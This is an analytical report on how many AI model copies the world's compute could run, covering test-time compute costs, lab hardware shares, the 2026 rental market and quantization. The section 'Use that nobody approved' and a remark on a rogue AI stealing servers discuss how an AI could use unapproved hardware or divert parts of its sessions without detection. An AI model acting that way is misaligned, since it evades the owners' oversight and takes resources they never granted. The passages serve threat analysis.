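The compute needed to run one copy is much less certain, and it affects the number of copies more than anything else. Longer contexts alone cut Kimi K2.6's output 40-fold, and choosing a frontier model instead of V4 Pro cuts the number of copies 11- to 58-fold. An estimate of the number of copies is therefore of little use without a stated model and context length.

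The number of workers depends about as much on how many tokens each one needs. Epoch AI's inputs range from 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day, a 33-fold difference, and harder tasks could fall outside that range. The V4 Pro row's 100 million workers would be 1.1 billion if each needed 240,000 tokens a day, and 34 million if each needed 8 million.

The table describes hardware at the end of 2025. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for agent capacity, the figures for agents roughly tripled by autumn 2026, to about 9 to 45 million frontier copies or 500 million copies of V4 Pro. Even the lowest figure is hundreds of times the staff of the frontier labs, so a small part of the 2026 hardware would be enough for AI copies to outnumber AI researchers. But there is still far too little hardware for frontier copies to outnumber the world's billion knowledge workers.

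## How much computing each task takes

Any count of worker-equivalents requires an estimate of how many tokens match an hour of human work. Epoch AI's inputs for that estimate differed 33-fold. The number is hard to estimate partly because operators can choose how many tokens a model uses on a task, and most models give better answers when they use more. Researchers call the computing a model uses during a task "test-time compute". A task that takes ten times as many tokens keeps a copy busy about ten times as long, so the same number of sessions finishes about a tenth as many tasks.

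### Where the extra computing goes

A reasoning model can spend inference compute on one long train of thought, so a 500-token reply may follow 50,000 tokens of intermediate steps, checks and fresh starts. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the score rose from around 20% to around 80% as the computing per problem grew 100-fold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

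Another option is to make many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%, but reaching 99% takes 44. The attempts can run in parallel without delaying the answer, but 44 sessions are then doing one worker's task. Extra attempts usually help less than this calculation predicts, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for a proof that software can check and much harder for a business plan.

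Agents use more computing when they take more turns, and each turn sends the whole history back to the model. If every turn adds *a* tokens, the total input over *n* turns is *a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2. At 3,000 tokens a turn, the total is about 2.5 million tokens for 40 turns and 9.7 million for 80, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input. Caching the context avoids most of the repeated computation, but the cache grows with every turn.

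### Tokens per hour of human work

At 60 tokens per second, a copy writes 216,000 tokens an hour. By Epoch AI's 2025 figure, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on METR's software tasks for each hour of human work, so one copy did the work of about 0.2 to 2 people while it ran. The table extends this to a million copies, all writing at the same speed.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Workers per copy | Workers from a million copies |
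|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.3 | 4.3 million |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 million |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 220,000 |
| 10 million | 0.022 | 22,000 |

Every row has the same number of sessions, but an employer would get 200 times as much work in the first row as in the last.

More recent evidence supports the figures near the top of the table, at least for software tasks that agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on those tasks, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. If "several" means three to five, an hour of human work takes an agent 12 to 20 minutes. A copy writing 60 tokens per second can produce at most 43,000 to 72,000 tokens in that time, which is below Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.

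AI coding sessions in 2026 often produce little text. In the AgentX recordings, the median number of turns is 43 and the median turn is 444 tokens. Multiplying these gives about 19,000 tokens, which take a little over five minutes to generate at 60 tokens per second. The product of two medians is only a rough guide to a typical session, and converting it into a number of workers would require knowing how long a person would have taken.

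METR's comparison leaves out failed attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failed attempts are as long as its successful ones, each completed task takes twice as many tokens on average. A person may also have to check which attempts failed.

Harder problems need far more computing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes tests on unsolved mathematics problems in which a model gets a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. A copy generating 60 tokens per second would take 4.6 hours to use up the allowance for one attempt and 18.5 hours for all four.

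One person can also keep several agents busy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to more than two and a half copies running around the clock. Those hours are the agents' running time, and the same work might have taken a person more or less time.

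### The falling cost of ARC-AGI-1

The best-known case of very high test-time compute is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which maintains the puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 that it had kept private. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results at two settings. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% and used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used 57 million tokens per puzzle. The second setting used 172 times as much compute as the first and raised the score by about 12 percentage points.

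One copy writing 60 tokens per second would need 11 days to produce 57 million tokens. ARC Prize recorded 13.8 minutes per puzzle, so the attempts must have run largely in parallel, together producing tokens as fast as more than a thousand such copies. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 to solve one of these puzzles.

The cost in dollars is much less certain than the number of tokens. ARC Prize raised its estimate for o3's high setting from about $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000, based on the price of a different OpenAI model, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize now lists $4,560, based on the later price of o3-pro. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested, and The Decoder reported that the released version scored only 41% to 53% at its low and medium settings.

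Other models soon reached similar scores at much lower cost. The mid-2025 figures below come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, a forum comment whose author had to assume the cost of Deep Think. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from ARC Prize, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

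| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 |
| Mid-2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | $44 (presumed) |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

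Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored o3's most expensive run at about 1/8,800 of the cost. The cost of scoring about 75% fell 55-fold in 11 months. Claude Opus 5 then reached 97.5% in July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than the previous leaders, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

GPT-5's result suggests that much of the saving came from using fewer tokens and from a lower price per token. Its output cost $10 per million tokens, so $0.51 paid for at most 51,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the average of 56,000 for a single o3 attempt. GPT-5 came within ten points of o3's six-attempt score using about one attempt's worth of tokens, at an eighth of o3's price per token.

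ARC-AGI-1 may exaggerate the general trend, because developers knew the test and could train for it. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. But results on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, also suggest that better models mattered more than higher spending. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best?*, o3-pro cost about nine times as much per puzzle as the ordinary o3 ($7.55 compared with $0.83) but scored lower (4.9% compared with 6.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 77% at $0.96 per puzzle, close to what o3 had cost.

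### Paying for unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

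OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved another three. The total cost was over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, for two and a half times as many solutions.

A budgeting accident gave another indication of what more money could buy. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so its failed attempts had used $545 to $572 each. The extra money produced one more solution, for $405, but they left that solution out of the score.

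More attempts helped with some problems much more than others. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and solved two other problems in one attempt out of three. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, 172 failures would suggest that the chance was below about 2%. Larger budgets might change that, but repeating the same attempt would be an expensive way to make progress.

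Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run. Across all attempts, the cost was about $44,000 per problem solved. Successful attempts mostly cost around $15 per hour of working time. At that rate, $220,000 would buy nearly 15,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

Those hours can run in parallel. The longest successful attempt took 84 hours, and there were only around 200 attempts. A developer with a million copies could run about 5,000 sets of 200 attempts in the same few days, or somewhat fewer if the agents delegate work to subagents. The cost per problem is therefore high for a customer but small for the owner of a large cluster.

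Requiring a formal proof also makes the mathematics seem to take more computing than it does. When an OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), showed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Without knowing how much computing those solutions took, it's hard to tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from larger computing budgets.

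### Ord's case for expensive first copies

Ord notes that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but each new task needs its own test-time compute. If each new level of ability depends on using much more of this compute, the strongest systems will be expensive to run. In his Forethought essay, he concluded that the first human-level models would then have less impact, and that securing a model's weights would become less important because a thief would still need enough hardware to run them at length.

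Ord kept both conclusions in the later GovAI report, but expected the security of weights to become only somewhat less important. He also expects access to become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a model writing as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica in a couple of minutes, and pointed to a new OpenAI tier that cost ten times as much.

Ord has since argued that developers have few alternatives to longer outputs. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. In principle, it could also improve a model without increasing the computing each task takes.

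He also thinks it is inefficient, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. In those charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from around 33% to around 66%, about half the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. Matching the full gain would take two such steps, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps each time they run the task. But it disputes that this expense will last, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

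Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. At the faster end of Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

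Some of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. The developer then runs the larger model's compute-heavy reasoning once, for training, instead of on every task. This weakens Ord's distinction between training compute and inference compute.

Epoch AI also thinks that reinforcement learning may be more efficient than Ord estimates. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axes of its charts, and each chart has only a few points. In a much smaller study, a better training method more than doubled the gain from each increase in computing. Doubling that gain would close the gap that Ord found and reduce his figure of 10,000 to about 100. His figure is therefore uncertain, though a small study can't show that the largest models would improve as much.

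The reply has weaknesses too, which Epoch AI mostly acknowledges. Models below a certain size may never become good general agents, however well developers train them. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the computing needed for real work may be falling more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

### Costs compared with human pay

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the first human-level system needed 100 times too much computing per task, closing that gap would take two years if the requirement fell tenfold a year, and almost three if it fell fivefold. Until then, Ord would be right about the shortage of workers. The o3 preview fits this pattern. Its most expensive run cost about 900 times what ARC Prize paid a person, but a little over a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro did better for about a tenth of human pay.

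However, that run was a demonstration with 1,024 attempts, and similar premiums are hard to find in ordinary software work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at tasks that frontier models complete half the time. It found that the models do these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer.

Total bills have risen because models now do larger tasks, and a job that takes a person a week should use more tokens than one that takes an hour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause from spending more on the same task. Ord's argument depends on a rise in the AI cost per hour of equivalent human work, but on these larger tasks that cost has stayed low. Benchmark results support his argument more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch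 and colleagues (2025) find that much recent benchmark progress was possible only with more expensive models, even though the price of any given score fell quickly.

The 3% figure also gives a rough estimate of the hardware needed. If a software engineer costs $50 to $100 an hour, 3% of that is $1.50 to $3 per hour of human work. vLLM estimates that a GB300 costs about $2.30 an hour to own and run, so an hour of work takes at most 0.6 to 1.3 hours of one chip. The true figure should be lower because the price includes the AI company's profit, although failed attempts could double it. A few million of these chips could then do the work of at least a million or so engineers. The estimated cost is far below that of an engineer, whereas Ord feared that early systems might cost more than the people they replace.

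The Erdős runs suggest that his argument still applies to the hardest problems models can solve. The first system to match people overall will probably need little computing for most tasks and a great deal for the hardest ones, so its owner could run it on only a limited number of hard problems at once. But after a model has found a proof, or a better way to train its successor, every copy can use the result without repeating the search. Each customer's question needs new computing, so heavy test-time computing is a greater obstacle to replacing millions of workers than to making a few important discoveries.

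## What share of the hardware one system could use

A company can run its model only on chips it owns, rents or takes from other uses, and nearly all of the world's AI chips already have a use. They are used to respond to customers, train new models, run research experiments and select the posts and advertisements people see. Many belong to rival companies or are in rival countries. The world totals in earlier sections are therefore upper limits, and the share one system could get has to be estimated separately.

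### Who uses the chips now

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate depends mostly on how long new chips take to install. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

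Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave figures for five labs. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of working hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
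| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five add up to 38%, or about half if only 12 million were running. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies own far more hardware than their AI labs use. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning hardware to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and serves Google's own models to businesses. Outside analysts thought that recommendation systems, which pick what appears on Facebook and Instagram, used about half of Meta's in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks the growth of these systems could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, so giving their chips to an AI lab would be expensive.

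The world's remaining chips run smaller companies' language models, open models such as DeepSeek's, and systems for video, biology and robotics. About a tenth of the hardware is in China, where an American company would struggle to rent it.

A lab also runs copies on only part of its hardware. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, so OpenAI was serving its users on about 5% of the world's working hardware. The company could have roughly doubled the number of copies by stopping all research, but it would also have stopped improving the model. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total, though OpenAI doesn't control those chips.

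In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Karnofsky and Amodei based their counts of AI copies on the hardware that trained the model, so they may have underestimated how much hardware its owner could use when it was ready.

### How many agents people already run

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform, three times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the frontier labs. This count excludes agents on its other platforms and all those that customers run. Li and Bye's estimate implies that one GB300 can run one to five frontier copies, so 30,000 agents would need 6,000 to 30,000 chips. That is 1 to 6% of the hardware Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by September. Anthropic could have run many more agents by taking chips from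 customers or training.

Meta's use of AI tools was of a similar size. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Most of those tokens were input. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, which implies an output of about 900,000 tokens per second. If each copy generates 40 tokens per second, that takes about 22,000 copies generating text at any moment, plus others waiting for tools.

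Each Meta employee therefore accounted for nearly a million output tokens a day. That is about a third of a worker-equivalent, by Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens for a day of human work. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who spent the full $300 would have two to nine worker-equivalents.

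The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all daily users used tokens at the rates of Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. That equals 5 to 100 million copies, each producing 40 tokens per second. One profession could use a large part of the world's hardware, although the upper figure assumes that every daily user spends as much as Apple allows.

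### The shortage in the spring

*The AI industry is running out of compute* (The Decoder, April 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the effects of rising demand for agents. Developers were using 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI by the end of March, up from 6 billion in October. Anthropic's service for developers had failed for nearly 23 hours over 90 days, which means it worked 98.95% of the time. The 99.99% that established cloud companies aim for would allow 13 minutes of failures. GitHub, which hosts software projects, limited heavy use of its coding assistant.

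Rents rose as well. The price of an hour on a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to an index from Ornn, which tracks chip rental prices. The cloud company CoreWeave began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, who had previously signed for one year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis had a close view of the market because it helps labs find chips to rent and surveys many providers and buyers for its own price index.

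These reports show that outsiders could find little spare capacity, but the owner of a model might still have had enough chips for a project it cared about. OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora, partly to free hardware for coding and business products. A lab that believed it had built a human-level system could divert hardware from its other products on a much larger scale.

Epoch AI asked in May whether the shortage would get worse. It estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while several measures of demand were growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion tokens per second for requests of 25,000 tokens. Demand would catch up with that supply in less than five months if it started at 4 billion tokens per second, or in just over three years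 if it started at 200 million.

The tenfold growth rate is the weakest part of this estimate. It is based on the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, but many of those tokens may be cached input, which takes little computing. Some of the growth may also come from small models that use little hardware. Epoch AI says it doesn't know the mix.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Evans attributes the crunch in the first half of the year to software development, the one use where demand had suddenly taken off. He expected this to change as new data centres opened and models became more efficient. If he is right, the shortage gives little reason to project tenfold growth for years.

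### The surplus in November

Rents kept rising into the autumn. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites an index from the startup Liquid Compute that put the rent for a B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described companies that were still finding it harder to rent enough capacity for their customers.

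Then a new US rule put a lot of hardware on the market. Since 19 November, data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that provide substantial computing to Chinese customers have needed a US licence to buy advanced chips. Some operators had bought chips to rent to those customers, and sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. By late November, Liquid Compute's index had fallen 7%, to $7.19.

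Talk of a wider glut followed, mostly from two sources. In a note to clients in the last week of November, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The other source is The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November.

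The claim about Anthropic became more definite as it spread. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that Anthropic had handed back the chips. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese business site, stays closer to the original, reporting that Anthropic may give up the cluster after mid-2027 and that neither company has confirmed this. It also cites analysts at New Street Research, who don't see a price collapse. They think SpaceX only brought small customers' rents close to what Anthropic and Google already pay.

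Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic wanted to rent much more. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), he also said rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, while large clusters for training were getting more expensive. He has chips to rent out, so his account needs outside confirmation. If he is right, the surplus is mainly in small blocks, which are enough for running copies.

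*AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, gives more detail from The Information's report. An executive at a company that runs models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30 to 40% in a few weeks. The head of another company had signed leases at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for chip rental contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. This evidence comes from a few people's deals and one event, in a market where most contracts are private. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that brokers saw some startups quietly trying to pass servers they had rented on to others.

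Price indices show a smaller fall. Ornn's index for the B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. For the B300, Ornn reports a 24% fall since mid-October and Liquid Compute a 7% fall since the end of October, so the size of the drop depends on the index and the starting date. Even after the fall, Liquid Compute's rent was 58% higher than a year earlier. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that chip rents rose 20 to 70% over the year.

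AI use soared in 2026, but spending on it slowed sharply as token prices fell, according to an Axios report that the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος relays in *AI* (2026). An economist at the payments company Ramp found that spending slowed most among the heaviest users, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

By December, anyone with enough money could rent chips that had been nearly impossible to find in April. The 50,000 H200s are on offer from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, or $6 million a day for all of them. They make up only about 0.1% of the world's hardware, too little to end the high rents, but they could run between 70,000 and 360,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, depending on whether AA-AgentPerf's untuned result or Epoch AI's index is more accurate.

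### Could a capable system outbid everyone else?

BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* based most of its estimates on the hardware used for one training run, arguing that competing companies would buy up the remaining chips, or that a government with AGI would keep it off machines it didn't control. In the comments on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this would hold for a few months at most. A company whose AI can replace skilled people in any remote job can turn rented chips directly into revenue, so it can outbid any other customer and use the profits to rent more. If two companies have such systems, they bid against each other, but the chips run human-level AI whichever company wins.

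By the earlier estimates, a GB300 runs one to five frontier copies, and each does about 0.43 hours of human work per hour. If customers paid $50 to $100 for an hour of that work, the chip would earn $21 to $213 an hour. That is 3 to 30 times the rent of a B300 in November, so the system could pay well above that rent, which supports Byrnes.

The result depends on customers paying human wages for AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices to win customers from each other, and open models push prices down further. At 3% of human pay, roughly what models cost on the tasks Redwood Research examined, the same chip would earn at most about $6 an hour, less than its rent. A single company with no close rival could outbid all other buyers for chips. If several companies had systems of similar ability, they would pass most of the gain to their customers, and many different systems would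 share the chips.

Another commenter objected that the process takes time, because customers have to decide to buy and cloud companies have contracts with others. BlueDot Impact's writers agreed that contracts would tie up some of the hardware. They expected the developer's share to grow but couldn't tell how fast. They also thought the period before the system spread might be long, since development could stall at around human level or governments could pause it. Byrnes answered that such events delay the next model but do little to stop an existing one from spreading to more chips. His reply seems right for a technical plateau, but a government that paused development might well restrict deployment too.

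Events in 2026 give some idea of how fast this can happen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and by May it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from a rival lab. From December it pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. This is the process Byrnes describes, with a system that still can't replace most workers. But Colossus 1 held only about 2% of the hardware working at the end of 2025.

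Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if the fastest-growing labs kept growing at this pace, supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing and quadruple it each year while the total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. Long-term contracts could slow this down, although a lab can buy out the current tenant, and Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX can be cancelled on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Byrnes's account is more convincing over several years than over the first few months, unless the new system is far more profitable than anything sold in 2026.

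### One, ten and fifty per cent

The table applies three shares to the hardware of autumn 2026, a little over 40 million H100-equivalents. It uses the earlier estimates that this hardware could run 9 to 45 million frontier copies or about 500 million copies of V4 Pro. Every figure would be lower if chips still awaiting installation were excluded.

| Share | H100-equivalents | Frontier copies | Worker-equivalents from frontier copies | V4 Pro copies |
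|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 90,000 to 450,000 | 120,000 to 580,000 | 5 million |
| 10% | 4 million | 0.9 to 4.5 million | 1.2 to 5.8 million | 50 million |
| 50% | 20 million | 4.5 to 23 million | 6 to 29 million | 250 million |

One per cent of the hardware is about as much computing as OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Several companies could now assign that much to a single project without shutting down their main products. It would be enough to run at least nine copies for every employee of the frontier labs.

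Ten per cent of the hardware is close to OpenAI's whole share at the end of 2025. A leading lab could run one model on that much if it gave up most of its research, or if it rented more hardware aggressively for a year or two. The model's copies would then outnumber the staff of all but the largest employers.

The five labs in Epoch AI's list together probably used less than half of the world's hardware at the end of 2025. For one system to get half, it would have to outbid other customers for years, a government would have to take over private data centres, or most of the big companies would have to adopt it at once. Even with half, frontier copies would do the work of at most 3% of the world's billion knowledge workers.

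### Use that nobody approved

A system that used chips without permission would be limited by how much hardware the owners could lose without noticing. Outsiders' estimates are too imprecise to reveal the loss. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork in its models. Only the operators and the customers who pay for the chips have records precise enough to show that some chips are doing unexplained work.

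One per cent of the hardware at a lab with 1.2 million H100-equivalents is about 4,800 GB300s. They could run 5,000 to 24,000 copies of a frontier model, and renting them would cost about $300 million a year at November's B300 price. In the spring, OpenAI's finance chief was spending much of her time looking for capacity, and a lab in that position would have had good reason to investigate a loss of this size. A startup renting servers it doesn't need may check them less often, at least until it finds someone to take them over.

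Hardware records are less useful for monitoring copies that a company runs on purpose. If these copies spent a small part of each session on something other than their task, the sessions would be only slightly longer and would use no extra chips. The records would look normal, so the company would have to examine what the copies were doing to detect the diversion.

Large shares would be much harder to hide. Renting 10% of the world's hardware would cost about $100 billion a year at November's prices, and taking it would interrupt services that many companies and their customers use daily. A system could plausibly use well under 1% of the world's chips without being noticed, which would still be enough to run thousands or tens of thousands of copies of a frontier model.

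## Running weaker models to get more copies

The same chips can run far more copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro than of a frontier model, so an operator who is short of chips can run more copies by using a less capable model. The main ways to do this are to store a model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), to build a smaller or sparser model, and to train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation).

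### Fewer bits per number

Developers typically start with 16-bit weights. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a smaller set of values, 256 at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. To keep the rounding errors small, the software divides the weights into blocks, often of 32, and gives each block its own scale, so the available values cover only the range that block needs.

An operator can store the weights in fewer bits but still calculate in 16 bits, or calculate in fewer bits too. Calculating in fewer bits saves processor time but adds more error, because it also rounds the intermediate results.

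*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collected published measurements for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. The first three rows below come from that paper and show the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which these models score about 70 to 80%. The last row comes from *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), which averaged four benchmarks.

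| Weights | Calculations | Models | Loss compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 bits | Five models of 12 to 15 billion parameters | At most 0.8 points |
| 4 bits | 16 bits | Three models of 12 to 15 billion parameters | 0.4 to 1.4 points |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | Qwen3-14B | 1.6 points |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 to 6% of its average score |

The loss can be larger on other tests. With 4-bit weights, two of the models lost about 4 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the smaller differences are noise. Some quantized models beat the originals on a coding test with only 164 questions.

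Larger models seem to lose less from reduced precision. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that models with 7 billion parameters tolerated 4-bit weights better than smaller ones did. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 tests on Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters. In those tests, one common 8-bit format caused no measurable loss, and 4-bit weights were often about as good as 8-bit ones.

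Most of these tests use short questions, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, which gives small errors more chances to matter. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) compared 8-bit and full-precision models on agent tasks. Three Qwen3 models did as well or slightly better at 8 bits, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worse.

How many extra copies lower-precision weights allow depends on the machine. Storing V4 Pro's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 frees 2.4 TB of memory, but on a GB300 rack that makes room for only about 14% more copies. On an eight-chip B300 server, the 16-bit weights wouldn't fit, and 4-bit weights leave more than twice as much room for context caches as 8-bit weights do.

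Batching also reduces the speedup. Kadvani and colleagues report that 4-bit weights made a single session 1.35 to 2.12 times faster, but made a batch of 256 sessions only 2% faster. In a large batch the processor is the bottleneck, and it still does all the calculations in 16 bits.

Quantizing the caches is more useful for running many copies, because a 4-bit cache takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. *HyperQuant* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Storing the weights at 4 bits raised perplexity from 7.16 to between 7.43 and 7.54, and storing the cache at 4 bits as well added only 0.07 to 0.11.

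The estimates for V4 Pro already include most of these savings, since its experts use 4 bits and most of its cache uses 8. At 2 bits, each weight could take only four values, and the model would probably lose much more accuracy while fitting only 2% more copies on a rack. The stronger reason to use 2 bits is that the weights would shrink to about 400 GB and fit on a single server with eight H100s, while the 4-bit version needs two. A rogue AI that could steal only older servers might accept the lower accuracy.

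### Smaller and sparser models

Two models that Alibaba released on the same day in April 2025 show the effect of using fewer parameters per token. Qwen3 32B uses all of its 33 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has almost as many but uses only 3 billion per token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. In data collected by Epoch AI, Qwen3 32B scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 62%.

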